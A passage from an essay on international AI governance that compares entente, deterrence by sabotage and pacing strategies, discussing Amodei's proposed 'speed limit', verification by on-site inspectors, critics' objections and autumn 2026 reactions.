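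Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei's language about China may discourage cooperation on AI. He doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and he cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more opposed to cooperating with it against a shared threat. He would instead emphasise what both sides stand to lose.

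### Can anyone check?

Amodei took the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A column in The New Indian Express objects that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. The 1963 test ban treaty likewise left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

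This is a strong objection to any agreement that relies on monitoring from outside, including the red lines that MAIM needs. On-site inspectors could do better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors worked for years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Embedding evaluators in AI companies would be similar, but the missile inspectors only had to check what left the factory. AI evaluators would have to follow the research itself, which neither government may want foreigners to see.

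In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should set its own pace at all. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He also thought Amodei already had too much power. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would suit the leading company. Outside evaluators would reduce this problem only if companies could not choose friendly ones or dismiss them.

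In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily towards them. The proposal partly answers Karpf's objection, because a law would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Amodei also argued that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. If he is right, the chance of drawing a bad card from Yudkowsky's deck could keep falling, though a few careless builders could raise it again.

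### Responses in the autumn of 2026

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September plan within 48 hours, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators too. But within 72 hours Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an issue of his newsletter, Alberto reported that China's state-run *Global Times* had described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. He thought this made a slowdown unlikely, though he also thought China was too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down.

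Amodei's essay only briefly mentions sharing data about incidents with Beijing. Doing so would help with deterrence and pacing without limiting anyone's AI. Under mutual threats of sabotage, it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. For pacing, it could provide evidence of danger that might make a laggard less willing to rush to catch up. It would do little for the entente, which treats China as an adversary to isolate until it accepts the coalition's terms.

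### Power, alignment and refusal

The strategies give different answers to three questions.

| | Entente | Deterrence by sabotage | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up with power? | A coalition of democracies | Today's great powers | Today's leading companies, under whatever rules governments add |
| What if alignment is hard? | The winner may lose control | Sabotage may stop a project before it goes wrong | Researchers gain time, but perhaps too little |
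| What if a rival refuses? | The coalition isolates and outcompetes it | Other states attack its projects | The leaders can slow down only until it catches up |

Only the entente aims at lasting supremacy for one side, so it would come closest to a singleton if it succeeded. Sabotage is meant to prevent a singleton, but a state that hid its project until it had a decisive advantage could become one without having made any bargain with the losers. Pacing could leave several companies and countries in place. A full pause, its highest level, would need much the same enforcement as MIRI's halt, which raises the same question about who controls the enforcers.

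The choice among entente, deterrence and pacing depends most on how hard alignment is. If researchers need only one more year, a modest lead could give them that time, and entente and pacing would differ little in practice. If they need twenty, no plausible lead is long enough, and neither strategy works without China's agreement. Deterrence could last longer because it does not require trust, but the risk of war would accumulate. A 2% chance of war each year would mean about a 33% chance over twenty years.

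Pacing is the strategy most vulnerable to a rival's refusal. A state that slows down because it expects others to follow has to speed up again, or use force, if they don't. Amodei would keep the chip controls in place, so his version of pacing still relies on the entente when cooperation fails. Tegmark argues that a country that refuses mainly endangers itself, so it should need little persuading. That argument is convincing only to a government that already believes nobody can control AGI, and in autumn 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing was acting as if it believed this.
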